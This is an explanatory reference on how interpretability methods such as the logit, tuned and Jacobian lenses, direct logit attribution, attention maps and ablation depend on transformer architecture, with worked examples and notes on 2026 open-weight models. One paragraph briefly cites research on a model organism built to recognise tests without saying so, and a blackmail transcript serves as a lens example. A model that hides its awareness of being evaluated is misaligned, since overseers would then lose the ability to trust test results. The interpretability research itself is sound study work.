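# Architectural assumptions built into interpretability methods

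## What does an interpretability method assume about the network?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and output. Researchers read the numbers inside a running network, or change them and observe the effect on the output, to explain the network's behaviour. They developed most of their current techniques on transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

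A network's architecture is its parts and the connections between them, which are fixed before training sets the weights. An architectural assumption is a structural feature that a network must have for a method to be defined, or for the method's output to mean what its users think it means. These assumptions seldom mattered in practice while nearly all the language models being studied shared one architecture. In 2026, several of the largest models with public weights differed from it in the parts that common methods depend on.

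### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. It first looks up each input token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. Older models also added a vector for the token's position in the sequence. Current models typically account for position later, inside the attention calculation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

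Each token position has a vector of constant width, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer normally has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. For the token at position t, a head computes a "query" from the vector at t and a "key" from the vector at t itself and at each earlier position s. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's width, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one. Call these weights a(t,s). The head's output at t is then

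Σ_s a(t,s) · W_O W_V x(s)

where x(s) is the vector at position s after normalisation, and W_V and W_O are the head's "value" and "output" matrices. Researchers call the query and key matrices together the QK circuit, because they determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices the OV circuit, because they determine what it copies.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, usually to produce a larger vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

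Two smaller parts, normalisation and the unembedding, matter a good deal for interpretability. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding is the network's final matrix, which turns the last residual vector, after one more normalisation, into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token.

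### The unrolled sum

Most recent language models have a pre-norm layout: each block normalises its own copy of the input, and the residual stream itself remains a plain sum. Let l count blocks, so that a layer contributes two, and let F_l stand for a block together with its normalisation. At one position the update is

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

(An attention block also uses the vectors at other positions, which the notation leaves out.) Applying the rule twice gives x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1), and applying it through all L blocks gives

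x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))

The final vector therefore exactly equals the token's embedding plus everything the blocks added. Attention output is itself a sum over heads, so the vector can be split further into contributions from single heads. Because the unembedding is linear, a logit can be divided among the same terms, a technique usually called direct logit attribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes this as decomposing the residual stream into additive contributions from every earlier component.

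The final normalisation makes it harder to split the logit into separate contributions, because RMSNorm divides by a scale s that depends on the whole vector, and so on every term. The standard remedy is to fix s at its value from the run being analysed, so that it scales every contribution by the same factor. Barez and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving normalisation out of their equations, and Zhang and colleagues also leave it out. With s fixed, the terms add up to the logit the model produced, but they do not give the logit it would have produced without a certain head, because removing the head changes both s and the input to every later block. Causal claims therefore also need an experiment.

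The original 2017 transformer instead normalises after each addition: x_(l+1) = Norm(x_l + F_l(x_l)). Each normalisation rescales everything that earlier blocks added, so the result is no longer a plain sum of the blocks' outputs. Much of the field's vocabulary assumes the pre-norm version. Researchers speak of components that "read from" and "write to" a shared stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in models, says the field "has coalesced around a particular interpretation" of the transformer along these lines.

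### Five assumptions

Five features of the standard transformer carry most of the weight in interpretability work.

- One additive stream. At each position a single vector carries everything that passes from layer to layer, and components change it only by adding to it.
- Attention as explicit routing. Whenever information moves from one position to another, it does so through an attention head, and the head has computed a weight for that pair of positions.
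- One position per token. Each column of internal vectors belongs to one input token, from the first layer to the last.
- Fixed depth. Every token passes through the same layers in the same order, and each layer has its own weights, so that "layer 12" picks out one place in the computation.
- The same components on every input. Every head and every neuron runs on every token, so a part that matters on one prompt is at least present on the next.

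Many architectural changes violate none of the five assumptions. In grouped-query attention, which Barez and colleagues list among the common variants, several heads share their keys and values, but each head still computes a weight for every pair of positions. Gated MLPs change the formula inside the block but still add their output to the residual stream. Even removing explicit position information violates none of the five. The novelty of a model's design is therefore a poor guide to whether existing methods will work on it.

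### How a method can depend on a feature

Some methods only work on networks with a particular architectural feature. An attention map displays attention weights, so the network must compute them. Direct logit attribution can only be used if the logits are computed from a sum of component outputs, because it divides that sum into each component's contribution.

In other cases the method still runs without the feature, but the usual interpretation of its output is no longer justified. The logit lens is an example. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a residual vector from the middle of the network, to see which tokens already score highest. Any vector of the right width yields a ranked list of tokens. Users read the list as the model's provisional answer, which is justified because later layers only add to the decoded vector. If later layers can drop or reweight that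 vector, the list looks just as plausible but there is less reason to believe it. This kind of dependence most needs watching because it produces no error message. Barez and colleagues warn that in deployed systems a steering vector, which is a direction that an operator adds to the activations to alter behaviour, can likewise stop working without any visible fault.

A method can also depend on an architecture because of its software or the computation it needs. Analysis code written for models with a separate key for every head will crash on a grouped-query model, but a programmer can fix it in an afternoon. Scale is a harder problem. In mixture-of-experts layers, a router selects a few of many small networks, called experts, for each token. These layers contain from 8 to 256 or more experts, according to Barez and colleagues, and the number of possible pathways makes the search for circuits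 (small sets of components that produce a behaviour) much larger. The larger search takes more computation but does not change what a circuit would mean.

The same measurement can fall under different headings depending on the claim it supports. "This head gave position 3 a weight of 0.8" describes one layer's arithmetic and requires only the attention weights. Using the same number to claim that "the answer came from the third word" also requires several of the five assumptions.

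### Four grades of survival

This reference gives each method family one of four grades for when a network lacks a feature. The scale is our own, not a standard in the field.

A method is graded "unchanged" if the same procedure supports the same reading on a different architecture. A sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, trains on vectors and makes no use of attention. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the transformer Pythia and to Mamba, a model that keeps a fixed-size memory in place of attention. It reports near-complete alignment between the two sets of features and infers that circuit analysis and causal tracing probably transfer as well. That inference goes further than the evidence. The Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and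 the Pythia dictionary 32,768, and the paper acknowledges that a larger pool of candidates may inflate the best match for each Mamba feature. Two networks can also hold similar features but move information between positions in quite different ways, and circuit analysis aims to describe how that information moves. The experiment does support grading sparse autoencoders as unchanged.

"Adapted" means that the method works after a stated modification. One example is direct logit attribution in a model with hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams and mix them at each layer. The mixing changes a component's output before it reaches the end of the network, but an analyst can recover additive terms by multiplying that output by the mixing matrices that all later layers used on that run.

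If a network violates a method's assumptions, the method still runs, but the usual interpretation of its results is unjustified. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and treats the change in output as the effect of the replaced activation. Barez and colleagues observe that in a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement may also change which experts later layers select, in which case the measured change combines the activation's effect with the effect of using different experts.

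An interpretability method is undefined for a network that lacks the object the method examines. For example, a method that reads attention maps is undefined for a Mamba layer, which has none. A researcher can derive a substitute matrix from the layer's recurrence, but that matrix is a new object and needs its own justification.

Each grade applies to a combination of a method and a missing architectural feature. For example, attention maps are undefined where a recurrent memory replaces attention, but hyper-connections leave them unchanged because each attention layer still computes its weights as usual.

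### Released models that drop an assumption

The models below all have public weights. "In part" means that the feature remains in some layers or in a weaker form. In addition to the differences listed in the table, the six models from 2026 have mixture-of-experts layers, so they do not meet the fifth assumption, that the network uses the same components on every input.

| Model | Released | Assumption dropped |
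|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2023 | Explicit routing (recurrent state) |
| Huginn | 2025 | Fixed depth (a repeated block of layers) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | One additive stream (mHC); explicit routing, in part (compressed attention) |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 2026 | One additive stream (attention residuals); explicit routing, in part |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | One additive stream (attention residuals); explicit routing, in part |
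| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | One additive stream (four gated branches); explicit routing, in part |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | One additive stream (mHC); explicit routing, in part |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | One additive stream (mHC); explicit routing, in part; fixed depth, in part |

More methods depend on the additive stream than on any other feature here, and it is also the feature that these recent releases have changed most often. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) presents mHC, a numerically stabilised form of hyper-connections, as an upgrade to the ordinary residual connection. Kimi (2026) describes the attention residuals in its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 as retrieving representations selectively across depth instead of accumulating them uniformly. Yandex also uses attention residuals in the much smaller *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which is more practical for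 experiments because it has an Apache 2.0 licence and roughly 3 billion active parameters per token.

Attention is being replaced more gradually, through hybrids that combine it with recurrent layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 of K3's 93 layers as Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent design, and 24 as a form of full attention. Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 and makes the other 24 sparse, so that each query attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. A complete set of attention maps from either model would cover about a quarter of its layers. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang serving software, reports that Alibaba's Qwen line has mixed recurrent and attention layers from version 3.5 through 3.8. It also describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Alibaba released the weights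 of a first small Qwen4 model on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Depth has changed least among the large releases. Huginn can repeat its block a variable number of times. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a milder case, in which most prompt tokens skip much of the computation in the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers. The model therefore activates 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while generating. All eight models keep a column of vectors for each token, unlike byte-level models, which merge a run of characters into one internal position.

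For closed models, most of these entries would be blank. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company did disclose a sparse mixture-of-experts design with 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active per token. That is enough to check the fifth assumption but not the other four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep the weights of their flagship models private. ChatGPT and Claude are known to run on transformers, but this doesn't establish the details, since DeepSeek-V4 is a transformer too. Without weights or code, an outsider cannot check whether such a model's residual path is still a plain sum, how its attention treats distant tokens, or whether every token passes through every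 layer. The outsider therefore cannot tell which methods validated on open models would give results that mean the same thing on closed ones.

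## What do the logit lens and tuned lens need from the residual stream?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and direct logit attribution all start from the unrolled sum. Each adds an assumption about what happens to a vector between the layer where a researcher reads it and the end of the network. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. Anthropic has since added a third lens, the Jacobian lens, and researchers in 2026 still use the logit lens widely.

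### Stopping the sum early

Split the unrolled sum at block l:

x_L = x_l + [F_l(x_l) + … + F_(L−1)(x_(L−1))]

The model computes its logits as W_U Norm(x_L), where W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens sets everything in the square brackets to zero, which leaves

logits_l = W_U Norm(x_l)

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues derive the lens this way for pre-norm transformers in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). The resulting logits are exactly those the network would give if block l and all later blocks were deleted, and reading them this narrowly needs no further justification. Reading them as the full network's provisional answer also requires the later blocks to mostly refine what the vector already contains.

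Curth and colleagues tested five families of pretrained models, with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, on short stories about relatives. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juan is Kenneth's" with the right word, which took two to ten steps of reasoning. In every model, the lens gave family words a very high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning, reached up to 50% accuracy on the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but dropped to 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a run of underscores. A correct answer at its intermediate layers was therefore a poor predictor of its output. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the missing chat format, which the model had learned to expect.

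### A two-token example

A small example network has vectors of width two, a vocabulary of two tokens, and a normalisation with no learned scales. Token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's is the second. The embedding is (1,0), layer 1 adds (0,2) and layer 2 adds (1,1), so the residual stream goes from (1,0) to (1,2) to (2,3). Adding the same number to both logits leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the margin of B over A. Before normalisation the final margin is 1, with −1 from the embedding, +2 from layer 1 and 0 from layer 2.

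RMS normalisation changes the margins. The root mean square of (1,2) is √2.5, or about 1.58, so the logit lens shows a margin of 0.63 after layer 1. The root mean square of the final vector (2,3) is √6.5, or about 2.55, so the margin falls to 0.39. Layer 2 raised both tokens equally, but this made the vector longer, and dividing by the larger scale shrank B's lead. Someone who looked only at the lens would probably conclude that layer 2 had lowered B relative to the other token. Dividing the earlier vector (1,2) by the final scale of 2.55 also gives a margin of 0.39, which correctly shows no change between the layers.

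This effect may be relevant to another finding by Curth and colleagues. In almost all their models, the probability of family words dips in the final layers, and they suggest that these layers recalibrate the prediction. The dip alone doesn't show whether these layers lower the answer's own logit or add to the vector in other directions.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution separates those two cases. Let c_0 be the embedding and c_1 to c_L the outputs of the blocks. Let u_j be the row of the unembedding matrix for token j, g the normalisation's learned factors, and s the root mean square of the final vector. Then

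logit_j = Σ_k u_j · (g ⊙ c_k) / s

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every term must use the same s because normalisation is not additive: normalising a and b separately and adding the results generally gives a different vector from normalising a + b.

Published formulas do not always follow this. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines a layer's attribution by normalising that layer's output alone and then applying the unembedding. The table compares the two procedures on the example, with RMS normalisation in both.

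| Source | Vector added | Margin before normalisation | Margin at the final scale | Margin if normalised alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1,0) | −1 | −0.39 | −1.41 |
| Layer 1 | (0,2) | +2 | +0.78 | +1.41 |
| Layer 2 | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (2,3) | +1 | +0.39 | 0 |

Normalising each part separately rescales the short embedding and the longer output of layer 1 to the same length, which removes the model's preference for B entirely.

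The example also shows that a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If layer 1 were removed and layer 2's output stayed the same, the final vector would be (2,1) and the margin would be −0.63. Removing layer 1 therefore shifts the margin by 1.02, while the attribution to layer 1 is 0.78.

Barez and colleagues also omit normalisation from the logit lens. Leaving out the division does not affect a ranked list of tokens, because dividing a whole vector by one positive number cannot change their order. Leaving out the learned factors can change the ranking, because they stretch some coordinates more than others.

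### The tuned lens

The tuned lens drops the claim that the later blocks add nothing. It gives each layer its own affine map, which is a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

logits_l = W_U Norm(A_l x_l + b_l)

The tuned lens is the same as the logit lens when A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero. Researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the maps, minimising the KL divergence between the model's final output distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over a body of text. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The training target is the model's final prediction, whether or not it is the right continuation.

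The tuned lens needs less from the residual stream than the logit lens does, because its trained map can correct for a change of coordinates between layers. van Duijn and colleagues write that it often reveals factual information much earlier in the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that interpretation. They compared lenses on prompts where the model must work out a step it never writes down, such as "Mars" before the answer "red". On that prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list if it appeared at all. Their explanation is that a map trained to predict the output learns to infer from early clues what kind of token is coming, and then ranks the most likely token of that kind first.

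They also found that the trained matrices did almost nothing in the first third of the network. Nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the vector b_l, which is the same for every input. An early readout that predicts the output well can therefore reflect what the map learned about text in general, and the residual stream vector may contain little of the answer. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each vector was to a directly readable answer before any further processing.

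### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic announced the Jacobian lens on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. It too puts a linear map in place of the later layers, but researchers compute the map from the network's derivatives instead of training it to predict anything. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes as one coordinate of x_l changes. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

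J_l = E[∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_l(t)]

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. The lens then decodes x_l as W_U Norm(J_l x_l).

When t′ equals t, the Jacobian lens differentiates "x_l plus the later updates", which gives the identity matrix plus the derivative of those updates. The logit lens keeps only the identity. When t′ is later than t, the derivative captures effects that attention carries forward to other tokens, which the logit lens and tuned lens leave out. The Jacobian lens therefore lists the words that a vector like this one tends, on average across contexts, to make the model produce now or later. It predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network, which its designers attribute to its purpose.

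On six sets of prompts with a known but unstated step, the newer method ranked that step higher than the logit lens or the tuned lens did, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It beat both even when its averages used as few as ten text samples. The team that invented the method also designed this comparison. The tuned lens matched the final output best at every depth, which is the criterion it was built for.

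The Jacobian lens needs a differentiable path from the vector being read to a final vector that the unembedding can decode. It also needs access to the weights to compute the derivatives. It doesn't need x_l and x_L to use the same coordinates, and the vector being read doesn't have to be in the residual stream. For example, in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to the recurrent memory of Mamba models.

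In exchange, the lens depends on an average derivative being a fair summary of the later layers. Derivatives describe small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole vector by J_l. If the later layers treat the vector differently on different prompts, the average may not describe any of those cases well. Gurnee and colleagues found the lens's readouts noisy in roughly the first third of the network. They don't settle whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the averaged map fails across so many layers.

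*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also applies the method, using a model built for research on whether models recognise tests without saying so. To choose layers, the researchers took the range that Gurnee and colleagues had found informative, 38% to 92% of depth, and mapped it onto their own 63 fitted layers. Fixing the range in advance prevents them from picking whichever layers happen to fit their labels. But they also assume that layers at the same relative depth do the same job in both models, an architectural assumption that isn't part of the method's formula.

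### What the lenses assume beyond addition

Addition guarantees that x_l is still present in the final sum, but not that the unembedding can decode it. The logit lens also needs a roughly shared basis across layers, so that the direction that represents "Mars" halfway through the network is close to the direction that raises the logit of "Mars" at the end. The architecture doesn't enforce this, since an MLP can detect a pattern in one direction and write the corresponding word in another.

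The assumption that layers share the same coordinates seems fairly accurate late in the network but poor earlier. On the "Mars" prompt, the logit lens listed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, as the Jacobian lens did, but before 58% of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Readouts also become meaningful at different depths in different model families. Among the models that Curth and colleagues tested, this happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in Qwen2.5.

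In models with tied embeddings, which use one matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, the logit lens has a predictable fault in the early layers. Before any block has run, the residual vector is the input token's embedding, and each candidate's score is the dot product of its own embedding with that vector. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is usually larger than its dot product with another vector of similar length, so the top entry tends to be the input token. This follows from sharing the matrix and is no evidence that the model expects the token to repeat. In the two-token example, the embedding (1,0) is also the direction that scores token A, so with tied embeddings the input was A, and the initial margin of −1 reflects only that. If the two matrices are separate, training can make the initial scores favour a likely next token instead.

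All three lenses also need a vocabulary to decode into, and they can identify only concepts that a single token expresses. In a transcript involving blackmail, the top entries of the Jacobian lens were the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that recovers the whole word. For each of about 12,700 common words, it averages activations from passages written to end just before that word. This enlarges the vocabulary, but a researcher must still choose the words beforehand.

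### Why post-norm models are doubtful

The derivation of the logit lens relied on the pre-norm layout. A post-norm model normalises after each addition, so setting the later updates to zero still leaves the later normalisations in place. The logit lens skips them by applying the unembedding directly to x_l. This would not matter if they had no learned factors, since normalising a vector that already has the standard size changes nothing. But with learned factors, each remaining layer multiplies the coordinates by its own factors, so the list no longer matches what the network would output with its later updates set to zero.

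An analyst can put the missing multiplications back, but it is harder to still treat the intermediate stream as a provisional answer, because each normalisation usually shrinks everything accumulated so far before the next block adds its output at full size. If the two-token network is post-norm, the stream after layer 1 is (0.63, 1.26), and layer 2 then adds (1,1). By the end, the network has divided the output of layer 1 by 1.58 and again by 1.97.

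Direct logit attribution works better than the plain logit lens here. If the analyst records all the scales from the run and applies them to each contribution, the final margin of 0.32 splits exactly into −0.32, +0.64 and 0. The appropriate grade for a post-norm model is therefore "adapted" for direct logit attribution and "unjustified" for the plain logit lens. Results from pre-norm models, the only kind Curth and colleagues study, cannot settle these grades. The Jacobian lens avoids the difficulty in principle, since its derivatives pass through every normalisation on the way.

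### Decodable or used?

Barez and colleagues object that the logit and tuned lenses are correlational. They argue that a decoded token is at most information that someone could recover from the activation. A lens could therefore correctly decode a word that later layers never use.

To test whether the model uses what a lens reads from the vector, Gurnee and colleagues changed the vector and measured how the output changed. They did this with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses. In one test, they removed the vector's component along the direction that a lens assigns to the unstated intermediate word. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. In another test, they exchanged the amounts of the vector that lay along the directions for two different words and left the rest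 unchanged. If the model uses the intermediate word, its answer should switch to the one that the new word implies. This happened substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two.

Jacobian directions have a built-in advantage in swap tests because the method defines them by their average effect on the output. Sww swaps that make the model name the swapped-in word therefore prove little, and swaps that change an answer that depends on the word, as in the multi-step questions, are better evidence. For this reason, Wang and Reid treat decoding and intervention as separate empirical questions. When they edited Mamba models on two-step tasks, the models often output the edited word itself instead of the answer that should have followed from it.

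Gurnee and colleagues also compared directions obtained without any lens. They recorded the model's average activation when asked about a concept, then split that vector into a part made from a few Jacobian directions and a remainder. In a task where the model is asked to think of an item and name it, swapping the first part brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, although the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance. This is evidence that the decoded directions are linked to what the model can report.

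The link doesn't extend to everything the model computes. When the team asked for the next word of a past-tense passage, the model supplied a past-tense verb, but "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when they asked directly about the time of the events. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the corresponding information.

Curth and colleagues pair the logit lens with a different causal test, activation patching. They change one relationship in a story, then restore the original vector at a single layer and position and measure how far the original prediction returns. This shows where the network still depends on the changed word. But it tests the whole vector, so it cannot confirm that later layers use the part the lens decodes as a token.

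## When do attention weights show where information came from?

The lenses decode the vector at one position but don't show which other positions supplied its contents. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, and every head computes a weight for each pair of positions. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes these weights as an advantage of attention because they give some indication of which positions are relevant to each computation.

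### Where a head reads and what it copies

Once a head has computed its weights a(t,s), it adds this vector to the residual stream at t:

h(t) = Σ_s a(t,s) · W_O W_V x(s)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the QK circuit, which sets the weights, is separate from the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. If two later positions give the same source the same weight, they receive the same vector from it.

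This separation limits what one head can learn. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" read from "keep", and the OV circuit then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in one-layer models.

If a researcher records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed, the head's output h(t) becomes a weighted sum over positions. Each source position s contributes a(t,s) · W_O W_V x(s), and these contributions add up exactly to h(t). Attribution graphs, a later method, also hold attention fixed.

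The same split extends direct logit attribution to single source positions. Through this head, position s adds the following to the logit of token j:

a(t,s) · u_j · (g ⊙ W_O W_V x(s)) / r

Here u_j and g are the unembedding row and learned factors from the earlier attribution formula, and r is the final normalisation's fixed scale. Summing over s gives the head's total direct contribution to the logit. An analyst can also compute this total from h(t) alone, without the attention weights.

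### Large weights on small vectors

An attention map shows the weights a(t,s) but not the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their vectors W_O W_V x(s) have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. Their contributions to the head's output then have lengths 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with the largest weight contributes least.

A head can give a token a large weight but take little information from it, because softmax weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues found that heads sometimes use certain tokens with small value vectors as a resting position. Researchers now call tokens that collect large weights this way attention sinks, and the first token of a text is a common one. To correct for them, Elhage and colleagues plotted value-weighted patterns, which multiply each weight by the length of the source's value vector.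 These patterns don't show the vectors' directions, so large contributions can still cancel each other or have no effect on the logit of interest. The formula for a single logit accounts for both length and direction.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. On the text "A B C A", it predicts B, because B followed A the first time. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer:

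1. At position 2, the earlier head puts its weight on position 1 and writes "the previous token was A" into the residual stream. Researchers call it a previous-token head.
2. At position 4, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A.
3. Its key at position 2 comes partly from what the earlier head wrote there, so the key matches the query, and position 2 receives most of the weight.
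4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues found heads like this in a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. They tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics could not help, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. If the current token had not appeared before, the heads attended to the first token and did nothing. The mechanism needs at least two heads, but after correcting a software bug, they found that two of the induction heads also depended on a head that reads the last several tokens.

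The induction head's attention map shows that B was copied from position 2, but not why the head read there. Replacing the first A with another token would remove both the match and the prediction, even though the induction head puts almost no weight on position 1. If the analyst holds the attention weights fixed, the first A also gets no credit for directing the head to B, because its influence ran through the key. Gradient-based attribution can miss this influence too, because when the softmax gives one position nearly all the weight, small changes to the key barely affect the softmax's output.

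Splitting a head's output while holding its attention weights fixed shows where the copied content came from, but not what caused the head to read there. Elhage and colleagues describe how one head's output can feed into another head through its query, key or value. Only the value route leaves the second head's attention weights unchanged.

### Following weights through several layers

From the second layer onwards, the vector at position 2 no longer represents only the second token. In the induction example, it already contains information about position 1 when the induction head reads it. After dozens of layers, a vector can contain information from every token before it, so a large attention weight on its position doesn't identify which token mattered.

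Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace weights back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix A, and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, which carries each vector forward at its own position. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

R = ½(A_L + I) · … · ½(A_1 + I)

Row t of R is supposed to show how much each input token contributed at position t.

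The calculation can be done by hand for "A B C A" in an idealised model where each layer has one head that puts all its weight on the expected position. In layer 2, position 4 takes half from itself and half from position 2. In layer 1, position 4 takes half from itself and half from position 3, while position 2 takes half from itself and half from position 1. Multiplying these shares gives each of the four tokens a score of one quarter. C therefore scores the same as B, although replacing C with another token would not change the prediction.

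Rollout goes wrong because it multiplies weights without checking what each head copies or whether the next head uses it. When one head's output feeds another's value, the combined weights are the product of the two attention matrices. But rollout ignores the pair's combined OV matrix, which may be close to zero. In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that these value-to-value combinations had little effect on performance, while the key-based combination produced the induction heads.

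### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention weights began with recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and produce a hidden vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, from which the network makes its prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying medical records and answering questions.

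Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect the prediction. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network in which each hidden vector depended on only one word. They suspected that the BiLSTM's weights agreed poorly with the gradients because each hidden vector could contain information from the whole text.

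A second test in "Attention is not Explanation" changed the weights of a trained network but left its hidden vectors alone. On one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Another set emphasised "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. For many texts in every dataset, very different weights gave nearly the same output. Mixing could account for this as well, because if all the hidden vectors were identical, any weights that sum to one would give the same average. The diabetes records were a partial exception. For patients with the disease, a few words gave strong evidence, and moving the weights away from them changed the prediction.

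Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately on each text, and no trained network had produced them. Finding another set of weights shows only that the original explanation isn't the only possible one.

They then retrained the BiLSTM with equal weights on all words. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. Because learned attention barely improved the score on AG News, that dataset offers little evidence about whether attention is useful as an explanation.

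Their most informative test gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table lists the simpler network's F1 scores. The "adversary" weights came from a second BiLSTM, trained to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights.

| Weights used | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
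| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter, since a different network can use it. The alternative weights were much less useful on every dataset except anemia. But this doesn't establish that the BiLSTM relied on the words the original weights highlight. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Attention weights are informative, but they don't reliably rank the input words by importance.

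In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) used experiments with human participants to test whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, on tasks where attention weights correlate with feature importance. Based on the results, they rejected attention as an explanation. The experiments measured how users responded to the maps, so they don't show whether a head moved information from one position to another.

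### Switching heads off

Ablation tests a head's effect directly by replacing its output and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output h(t) to zero at every position. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset instead, which is less likely to give later layers inputs unlike those in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that such interventions are stronger evidence than attention maps. They also warn that heads can duplicate each other. If two heads copy the same token, removing one may change little even though removing both destroys the behaviour. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the head did nothing in the original run.

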